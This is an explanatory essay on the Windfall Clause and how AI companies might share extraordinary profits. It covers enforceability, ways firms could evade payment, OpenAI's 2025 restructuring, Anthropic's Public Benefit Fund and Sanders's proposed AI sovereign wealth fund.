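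Bova and colleagues also assume that the promise takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Such an assurance contract prevents free-riding, because no firm can stay out and enjoy a safer race at the others' expense, but it also lets a single refusal stop the Clause. Competitors include any in China, and Bova and colleagues leave agreements across borders to future work. Their other assumptions are that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that the winner pays.

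Other models of the race give partly similar results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms choose when to release a dangerous AI system, and the fear of coming second makes them release it too early. If the winner and loser split the prize equally, that pressure disappears. The paper cites the Windfall Clause as a way to do this, but the 2020 proposal sends the money to a distributor and gives the losing firm nothing. The loser benefits only if it cares about the causes the money funds, so the effect again depends on donation enmity.

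*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that have no clause and can change speed at any moment. When they are level, both pause if they are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle but race if they are far beyond it, so greater danger doesn't always bring restraint in this model. The models also give different results on secrecy. In the 2016 model, firms often take fewer risks when they know less about each other. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

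### Who controls the donations

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. In 2023, a writer using the name Larks challenged that assumption in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. Larks expects a signatory's managers to choose where the money goes, because "the benefit of humanity" is vague and humanity as a whole is unlikely to sue.

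Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company gets 10% of the profit to spend on anything. If a clause takes half the profit, the executive's own share falls to 5%, but he or she also directs the half that the clause takes, as long as it goes to philanthropy. Very rich people often care more about political and social causes than about more personal spending, so many would prefer the clause. Ordinary shareholders, including pension savers and anyone with an index fund, would get less under it.

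A clause like this would make winning more attractive to the people who run AI labs. It would also make losing worse for them, because a rival with opposing politics would have trillions of dollars to spend on causes they dislike. Larks concludes that the clause would probably speed up the race.

The model above can include this objection if the winner and loser have different donation enmities. Suppose again that enmity is 0.5, the pledge is half the prize and the lead is 0.2. Suppose also that the winner controls the donations and has a donation enmity of 0.1, while the loser's is 0.9. Winning safely is then worth 0.95 and losing safely is worth 0.3. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.29, compared with 0.4 without the clause, so the clause raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 71%.

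Ben West, replying to *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, pointed out that the 2020 proposals all pay a body that the AI company doesn't control. Larks accepted this, but was criticizing how people had tried to carry out the idea in practice, and knew of no firm that had set up a binding trust. West also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve the executive's incentives, but thought it would leave little of the original idea, because shareholders who already gave to charity could count the Clause towards what they would have given anyway. Another commenter, Misha Yagudin, asked whether board oversight would help. Larks thought it would stop gross abuses but not much else, since technology founders often fill their boards with friends or hold shares with extra votes.

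Larks proposes that all the firms name the same beneficiaries in advance. They could pay everyone in the world an equal amount of cash, for example, or even put the money in a bank account and never touch it. That would remove most of the problem, because the winner would no longer have any choice about where the money goes. The objection is a good one against a vague promise, but it is weak against a contract with an independent distributor. It still applied to real promises in October 2026. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund is a company that Anthropic will wholly own, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* lists the choice of beneficiaries among the questions AI companies had left open.

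### Whether the promise binds

Once the profits arrive, a firm that has signed might argue that it never owed anything, because courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the distributor can promise something in return, such as publicizing the firm's donations, which makes the deal an ordinary contract. They add that even without such a promise, American courts tend to enforce pledges to charities. Some states, including California and New York, require that somebody has acted on the pledge, but setting up a distributor would count.

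A shareholder might also ask a court to block the payments as a breach of the directors' duties. Judges in Delaware weigh the harm to innocent third parties before issuing such an order. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan, the judge thought the shareholders would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm. He still refused to rewrite the deal, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the terms they wanted. A distributor that had behaved properly would be in a similar position to Kinder Morgan. In the takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, a court did block a buyer's contractual rights, but that buyer had helped to shut out a rival bidder.

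### Escape routes

A firm doesn't have to deny the contract to avoid paying. It could try to make sure that the profit appears somewhere else.

The simplest way for a firm to avoid paying would be to move the profit to a subsidiary or a sister company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. A parent's accounts normally include the profits of companies in which it has a majority stake. Shifting profits to escape a debt might also break the law on fraudulent transfers or the duty to perform a contract in good faith. This is a good answer if the parent signs, but a lab that belongs to a larger group can't bind its parent on its own. A company in which the signatory holds only a minority stake would probably also fall outside the contract.

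A firm could pay out its profits as dividends before the distributor can claim the Clause payment. This wouldn't reduce what the firm owes, which depends on profit before dividends, but it could leave the firm without the money to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, after accounting for its debts, and that a binding Clause payment is a debt. This protection doesn't apply if the promise isn't legally binding when the payment falls due.

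A firm could also try to avoid the Clause by selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit too. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion to the firm, which would owe two-thirds of that under the Clause, leaving $1 trillion for shareholders. If the firm sells the AI for $1.5 trillion, it owes two-thirds of the price, and shareholders get only $500 billion. Shareholders lose from any sale below $3 trillion, and at $3 trillion or more the distributor gets at least as much as it would have without the sale.

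That works only if the firm's shareholders have no stake in the buyer. John Bridge, who studied the Clause as a law student, describes a sale in which they do. A major shareholder of company A realizes, before outsiders do, that one of A's business units will probably produce a windfall. A sells the unit to company B for new shares in B and passes those shares to its shareholders.

Suppose the market values the unit at $100 billion and valued B at $10 billion before the deal. A's shareholders end up with ten-elevenths of B. A has made at most $100 billion on the sale, so if it earned little else that year, its profit is still below the level at which payments begin. When the unit later earns trillions, almost all of the profit goes to A's shareholders, as it would have without the sale, but B never signed the clause. The low price doesn't matter to them because they own the buyer.

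O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim to have found every loophole, and they expect the drafting to need a lot more work.

### What a court would award

The distributor could sue over a sale like that, but Bridge argues it would probably recover far less than it lost. Bridge's main worry in *England & Wales & Windfalls* is the lack of useful remedies.

When someone breaks a contract, an English court usually orders them to pay damages that put the other side where it would have been if they had kept the contract. The court counts only losses that both sides could have seen as reasonably likely when they signed. If a loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chance that they would have happened, but ignores any chance that is merely speculative.

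If the firm has already earned the profit, this isn't a serious obstacle, because the amount it owes is clear. But Bridge expects most breaches to come earlier, when the windfall is still a forecast. The distributor would then have to persuade a judge that the firm was about to earn more than 1% of the world's output, while the firm disputed this and held the best evidence.

Suppose a firm privately thinks it has a 50% chance of a windfall on which it would owe $500 billion. Keeping its promise then has an expected cost of $250 billion. If the firm breaks the promise and a judge puts the chance at 2%, it pays $10 billion in damages plus legal fees. If the judge dismisses the windfall as speculation, it pays only the fees. Economists call it efficient breach when breaking a contract and paying damages is cheaper for a firm than keeping the contract.

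A court can instead order a firm to do what it promised (specific performance). But English judges have discretion over this and usually refuse if they think money would be an adequate remedy, as they might with a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the firm break a contract with an innocent third party, so an honest buyer of the AI would keep it.

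Bridge suggests some fixes. The contract could leave the size of the loss to a panel of experts, but the firm would push for experts who doubted that a windfall was coming. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic prospect, but a judge might strike that out as a disguised penalty. A promise of shares is more likely to work, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Requiring the firm to give notice before it transfers any AI technology would also help, because the distributor could then go to court before the sale.

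These are a student's conclusions, and Bridge recommended getting an experienced barrister's opinion before relying on them. He shelved the project in 2023. But whatever the finer points of English law, anyone who sues over a future fortune that seemed unlikely faces the basic difficulty of proving that it was more likely than it seemed.

### The rest of English law

*England & Wales & Windfalls* finds fewer problems elsewhere. English judges rarely second-guess directors, so signing would almost certainly be lawful. A firm can make a binding promise without getting anything in return if it signs a formal document called a deed. Dividends aren't a serious loophole, because an English company can pay them only out of profits.

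Good faith is more troublesome because English courts seldom imply a duty to perform a contract in good faith, and have often read even a written one narrowly. American contract law does imply this duty, and the 2020 report relies on it to catch evasions that nobody thought to ban. Bridge would state the contract's purpose at the start, include general and specific duties of good faith, and ban the most obvious evasions.

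Competition law could also cause trouble if many AI firms signed and advertised the fact. The British regulator might see this as rivals signalling that they would compete less hard. It could then fine them up to 10% of their worldwide sales, and their promises would be void. A firm that had just earned a windfall might willingly pay the fine to get out of its promise. Bridge considers action by the regulator unlikely, but advises signatories not to publicize the Clause or urge rivals to join.

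That advice is hard to combine with the contract that Bova and colleagues propose. Under that contract, each firm's promise depends on all its rivals signing, and the purpose is to reduce the pressure to compete on speed. O'Keefe and colleagues are less worried about the law in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission has acknowledged that companies can work together on social responsibility without harming competition. It's doubtful that the Commission's statement covers an agreement that works by slowing a race.

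Bridge concludes that British firms should look for another country's law to govern the contract and that foreign firms should avoid English law. The leading American labs can easily follow this advice. But it may not solve the problem of damages, because Bridge describes the rules on remedies as broadly similar in all common-law systems, which include those of most American states.

### Outspending the distributor

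Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more general doubt in 2020. A firm that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. The people who wrote the contract, perhaps decades earlier, might have had a budget of $10 million, one millionth of that amount.

Leike looked for legal battles anywhere near as lopsided. When American states sued the tobacco industry over the cost of treating smokers, the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. For a ratio of a million to one, the companies would have had to spend under $8,000. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two people over a leaflet and won. The defendants represented themselves and spent about £30,000 in ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million pounds. Even that ratio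 was below a thousand to one.

Leike admitted that the figures were invented, and $10 trillion is too high for the brackets in the 2020 proposal. With gross world product at $128 trillion, a firm with a profit of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. But $2 trillion is still almost 200,000 times the imagined drafting budget.

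Cullen O'Keefe, the 2020 report's lead author, wasn't fully persuaded. He agreed with another commenter that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another trillion dollars won't do much to change a judge's mind. He also thought the result would depend on who was owed the money. Billions of people owed a few dollars each would struggle to organize a lawsuit, but a single recipient owed the whole amount would have a strong reason to sue. The contract could make the firm pay the recipient's legal costs and include standard protections from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is based. O'Keefe would prefer to turn the promise into a financial security, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

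This answers much of the point about money, because a recipient with a good claim to $2 trillion could probably borrow whatever it needed for the trial. Its drafting budget is therefore not the right measure of its strength in court. But it couldn't go back and improve the contract, and the firm's lawyers would have years to search the text for the single gap they needed.

### A firm stronger than the courts

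All these remedies depend on the firm obeying the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize that any firm that owed a large sum under the Clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers, or use its own AI to win cases it ought to lose.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing their decisions. The contract could also give the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. Most of these protections are further promises by the same firm, which could break them as easily as the promise to pay. A stake handed over at the start is different, because the firm would have to take away something the distributor already owned instead of just failing to pay. But property rights also depend on courts. They accept that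 the Clause can't guarantee the rule of law, and a firm that could ignore a court order might be able to ignore a tax bill too.

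## What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

No leading AI company has signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made their own promises instead. OpenAI's first promise, made in 2019, came closest to the Clause, but the company dropped it before it produced any money for the public.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. It capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their investment for the first ones, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

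Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, who were taking less risk, but it didn't publish the full terms.

Like the Clause, the cap cost investors nothing unless the company became extraordinarily profitable. But it was much harsher once it applied, because the nonprofit would get every dollar above the limit, whereas the top rate in the 2020 brackets is 50%. The cap also depended on how much people had invested rather than on the size of the world economy. If the first investors had put in $1 billion in total, the nonprofit would have begun to collect once they had received a cumulative $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of one year's GWP.

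### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI removed the cap on 28 October 2025. It turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated social purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Every owner now holds ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft then held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's percentage falls whenever the company sells new shares to someone else.

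The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The higher the price is above that threshold at that point, the more shares the foundation gets. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. It would make the company worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. If the price rose twentyfold by 2035 but fell below the threshold by 2040, the foundation would get no extra shares. OpenAI describes the additional shares as "significant" but doesn't give a number, so outsiders can't work out what the warrant is worth.

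### What the nonprofit gave up

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. To compare the two arrangements, the table assumes the caps would have let investors and employees receive $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit got anything. The real figure isn't public. The table leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
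|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation is better off with the shares until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, it gets 74 cents less of each extra dollar than it would have under the caps. This is because the foundation gave up a claim on nearly all of an enormous success in return for a smaller share of any success. Higher or lower caps would change the threshold but not this pattern.

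That is a sensible exchange for a charity that wants to spend money soon. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. OpenAI also argues that the simpler structure helps it raise capital and hire people. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. The company's ability to raise capital matters to the nonprofit too, since a share of the excess is worth nothing if the company can't afford the computers it needs to earn any excess.

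But it is a poor exchange for sharing a windfall, because the nonprofit gave up the most if profits turn out to be very large, which is the case the cap was for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the harshest version of this criticism in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He points out that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits, in a company worth well over $500 billion if those rights are counted. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thinks a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. At a valuation of $500 billion, the difference between the nonprofit's 26% stake and a 50% stake is $120 billion.

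OpenAI replies that the warrant gives the foundation more if the company does extremely well. This is the right kind of answer because it addresses the case in which the foundation lost most. But without knowing the number of shares, outsiders can't tell whether the warrant offsets a tenth of the loss or most of it.

### Who agreed to the exchange

In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit traded its right to the company's excess profits for shares. This broke no promise, because the nonprofit owned that right and its board voted unanimously for the trade, with advice from independent financial advisers. However, when the deal closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

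The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with them. They let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not what stockholders would earn. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people with no vote on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of important changes in governance.

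These conditions do more for safety than for sharing. They don't set a minimum for what the foundation must give away each year or require it to spend anything outside the United States.

The distributor under a Windfall Clause could also give up its claim on the firm. A firm that expected to pay hundreds of billions of dollars could offer a smaller sum right away, and the distributor's managers might accept if they had close ties to the firm or just wanted money to spend. A contract that binds the firm therefore also needs a rule about when the distributor can sell or give up its rights, which OpenAI's nonprofit could do after six years.

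### What the foundation is spending

Taylor's announcement committed the foundation to spending $25 billion on health, including cures for diseases, and on "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against harm from AI. The commitment was about a fifth of what the foundation's shares were worth at the time and had no deadline.

The foundation's first large step was a $1 billion commitment in 2026, Boston 25 News reported. That is less than 1% of its $130 billion. American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their endowment a year, which would be $6.5 billion on that sum. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock, which will be easier to sell if OpenAI lists its shares in 2027 as planned.

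A cure for a common disease would benefit everyone who could get the treatment, wherever they live. But research money tends to go to places that already have laboratories, so a poor country could wait years for any benefit and have no say in the priorities. The foundation's mission covers all of humanity but gives no particular country a claim on the money.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its promise on 18 October 2026, a month before it listed its shares. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company is committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers affected by AI.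 It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the listing, and the sale closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only issued shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees and others, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

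*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts the fund's 5% at about 847 million shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, they were worth about $82 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the price was $88.91 a day later, which reduced the value of the shares to $75 billion.

The fund's stake has probably fallen below 5% already. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* put Anthropic's total at 16.9 billion shares on 30 September, and the fund's 847 million shares are 5% of that. Anthropic has since sold roughly 1.4 billion new shares to the public and to suppliers such as Google and Nvidia. If the fund received no more shares, its stake is now about 4.6%.

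### What is settled and what is not

Reports from around the time of the listing disagree about whether the fund has received its 5%. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, says it has. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published on 23 November 2026, still describes a plan. If stockholders have yet to vote, approval is very likely, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to carry an ordinary vote by themselves.

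The baseline was secret in October but is now the listing price of $83, according to UA.News. The board therefore cannot add shares until the price passes about $124.50.

The fund's governance was less settled. Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters that Anthropic said in October it would give details in the coming months and publish a report on its progress towards its mission. But we already know the most important feature, which is that the fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity because an LLC can switch between kinds of giving, including payments to individuals that a charity might not be able to make.

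Unlike a private foundation, an LLC also doesn't have to spend 5% of its assets a year, and it can disclose less. Anthropic can't claim a tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so it has some financial reason to pass them on. Until then, the shares haven't really left the company. Other stockholders lose part of their claim on the profits only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away, not when the shares move to a subsidiary. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention for the future than "an act now". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favor while keeping control.

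The makeup of Anthropic's board partly addresses that criticism. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors who decide whether to give the fund another 2%. The founders elect the other three through a special share. This is a better safeguard than an ordinary company would have, but the trustees choose their own successors, and the intended beneficiaries have no say in the choice.

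Announcing the fund before the listing also helped with one of the legal problems of the Windfall Clause. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that the early announcement let investors know what they were buying. A stockholder who bought at $83 after reading about the fund would have a weak case that the directors had given away 5% of the company, but a stronger one if the stake later grew to 41%.

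### Fifteen per cent or forty-one

The fund's eventual size depends on what "every 50% increase" means. If each increase starts from the previous threshold, the share price has to reach 1.5, 2.25 and then about 3.4 times the baseline, with the thresholds getting further and further apart. If each increase is half of the original baseline, the thresholds are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline.

| Share price | Multiple of the baseline | Fund's stake if steps compound | Fund's stake if each step is half the baseline |
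|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |
| $1,660 | 20 | 19% | 81% |

These are the most the board could give under each reading, since every step is at the board's discretion. If the company were worth ten times its listing value, or about $15 trillion, a 15% stake would be worth $2.25 trillion and a 41% stake $6.15 trillion. The difference of $3.9 trillion is about 3% of gross world product in 2026.

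UA.News says each rise is measured against the listing price, which fits the larger figures. But steps of half that price would give the fund an impossible 101% of the company at 25 times the listing price, so either the steps compound or there has to be a ceiling. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that Anthropic had announced neither a ceiling nor how it would count the steps. Compounding seems the more natural reading of a promise without a ceiling, but the difference doesn't matter in practice until the price reaches $166.

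Anthropic would lose little by publishing the schedule now. If the price reached $166 before publication, the two readings would differ by 2% of a company worth around $3 trillion, or $60 billion, and stockholders would have a strong reason to press for the smaller one.

### The founders and employees

Anthropic calculates that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for a quarter of that. The rest comes from pledges by the founders and employees and from the company's promise to add to employees' gifts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The table gives estimates for each part, based on published figures and the 16.9 billion shares that existed before the listing.

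| Part | Shares | Share of the company | Who chooses the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5% | Anthropic |
| Founders' pledges | About 1.35 billion | 8% | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | 1.4% | Each employee |
| Company's additions to employees' gifts | More than 550 million | 3.3% | Each employee, through the original gift |

These add up to about 18%. The largest part is the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, which AsiaOne values at $112 billion at the listing price. The promise is personal, so the company can't be held to it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell most of their stock.

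The employees' scheme has gone furthest. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each that a more recent hire donates. About half of the staff take part. Protos found in the company's filing that employees had donated shares in August and that Anthropic had matched them in October with about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion. That is only about a twentieth of the shares it has set aside for matching, but the fund had made no transfers by the time of the listing.

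Some of the donated shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later, so charities may not receive the money for years. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their stock until spring 2027. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, warns that spending so much money well is hard.

This is close to what Larks worried about, that the people who win the race also decide which causes benefit. The founders will direct more money than the fund does, and will do so as individuals. The worry is smaller for employees, because thousands of them are choosing, with different priorities, and none of them decides how fast the company builds its next model.

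### Compared with the Windfall Clause

Neither company has promised what the Clause asks for, which is a fixed share of profit owed to somebody else.

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yearly profit above 0.1% of GWP | None for the 26%; a tenfold rise in share price over 15 years for the warrant | None for the first 5%; each 50% rise in value for the rest |
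| Discretion over the amount | None | None over the shares it holds | The board decides on every 2% |
| Who could enforce it | The distributor | The foundation, and state attorneys general on its behalf | Nobody on behalf of the beneficiaries |
| Recipient | A separate distributor | A nonprofit that shares most of its directors with the company | A subsidiary of the company |
| Reach beyond the United States | Worldwide by design | Worldwide in its mission, with no set shares | Possible, but not promised |

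The companies' promises can provide money sooner than the Clause would. Under the Clause, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing yet, but their shares are already valuable. A fund that holds those shares can sell some and spend the money years before a windfall, including on countries that lose work to automation early.

A large enough stake could also bring in more during a windfall than the 2020 brackets would. A firm with a pre-tax profit of 2% of GWP, about $2.56 trillion in 2026, would owe $268 billion under those brackets. After tax at 21%, a 15% stake would represent about $303 billion of that year's profit, and a 5% stake $101 billion. The fund might not receive this as cash, since the company could reinvest its profits instead of paying dividends, but the shares should then be worth more.

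The OpenAI Foundation's commitment is easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The foundation is a separate legal body that already owns its shares, and two attorneys general can act if its directors misuse them. Anthropic's fund also owns shares, but is itself owned by the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over that duty, so a worker in Kenya who lost a job to Claude could not sue the company for failing to share its gains.

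Anthropic could fix most of this without changing the amounts. It could give the shares to an independent charity, as it already does on a smaller scale under its promises to employees, and make the 2% steps automatic. It would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an LLC, and stockholders would bear a definite cost.

### How much might leave the United States

Neither company has so far set aside a share for people in other countries, although neither needs a vote in Congress to send money abroad. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press in May that she hoped everyone around the world would share in the prosperity AI creates. The company's more specific plans concern disruption to jobs. It recently gave $50 million to San Francisco, though not from the fund. At least one of its co-founders will donate to the Trump Accounts savings program for American children,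 according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

Companies have a good reason to favor causes at home. Unlike people in Malawi, American voters and politicians can tax them, regulate them or block their data centers. If goodwill is part of what a company gets for its promise, it will get more by spending where it needs permission to operate.

The employees may send more abroad than their employer does. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to groups connected with AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar and has long supported health programs in poor countries. In July, Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker also connected with these groups, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that mostly recommends programs in poor countries, such as malaria prevention. But AI safety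 and animal welfare groups will compete for the employees' donations, so nobody in a poor country can count on them when making plans.

### Other developers

No other leading developer appears to have made a promise on this scale that is tied to AI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, pledged in October to donate some of his SpaceX shares, but he has tended to avoid traditional philanthropy. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, through their own LLC. That is a larger proportion than Anthropic's founders have pledged, but the promise predates the current AI boom and doesn't commit Meta.

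Google made a smaller promise when it went public in 2004. Its founders wrote that they intended to give a charitable arm about 1% of the company's equity and profits. The promise didn't provide for a larger share if Google became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which it later did. Nvidia, which earns more from AI than any of the labs, doesn't appear to have promised any share of its profit.

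Chinese developers have made no comparable commitments either. The nearest equivalents are from 2021, when the Chinese government was pressing rich companies to support "common prosperity". Alibaba and Tencent, which both now build AI models, each pledged 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, to social programs. The money was mainly for use in China, and the sums were fixed, so they won't grow if AI makes either company much richer.

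## A national fund that owns shares in AI companies

A government can take shares in AI companies for its own citizens without another country's agreement. In 2026, American politicians and companies suggested several ways to do this, from a voluntary gift of 5% of each company to a compulsory transfer of half.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public wealth fund. Someone who owned 10% of a company before the tax would own 5% afterwards.

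The tax would apply to any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. This probably includes Nvidia. The tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law, or within 90 days of when a company reached the threshold. A company like Google would also have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest, so that the fund would own half of the AI business only. That is very little time, because Google's search engine and AI models depend on each other.

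Sanders estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Each year it would pay 5% of its market value to the Treasury, initially $350 billion. Dividing all of that equally among about 342 million Americans would give each person roughly $1,020 and leave nothing for health care, education or housing, which Sanders expects to pay for later if the companies keep growing.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress draws up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Besides the chair and vice chair, the commission would have one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. With half the shareholder votes, the commissioners could block any measure that needed a majority but couldn't pass one alone.

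They might not keep that power for long, because each company pays the tax only once. Anthropic's sale of roughly 1.4 billion new shares in November would have reduced a 50% stake to about 46%.

Unlike the Windfall Clause, the bill applies whether or not a company makes a profit, so OpenAI and Anthropic would owe half their shares despite their losses. A start-up whose AI revenue grew from $199 million to $200 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares. Its founders would have a strong reason to keep its revenue below the threshold, or to sell to a larger company that had already handed over half its shares.

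The bill had virtually no chance of passing when Sanders introduced it, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. But Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported the 50% transfer.

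### Smaller stakes by agreement

An OpenAI policy paper had already called in April for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people with no investments, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). But the paper didn't commit OpenAI to anything. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory", and by June the company had received more than 400 responses to them. In November, an OpenAI executive proposed a further agenda that included employee ownership and profit-sharing, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*.

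A more definite offer emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible contributors, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that any of them had agreed.

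The table compares the proposals, assuming each fund pays out 5% of its value a year. The middle column applies Altman's 5% to the same companies as Sanders's bill.

| | Sanders's 50% | 5% of the same companies | 5% of OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Yearly payout | $350 billion | $35 billion | $2.1 billion |
| For each American | $1,020 | $102 | $6 |

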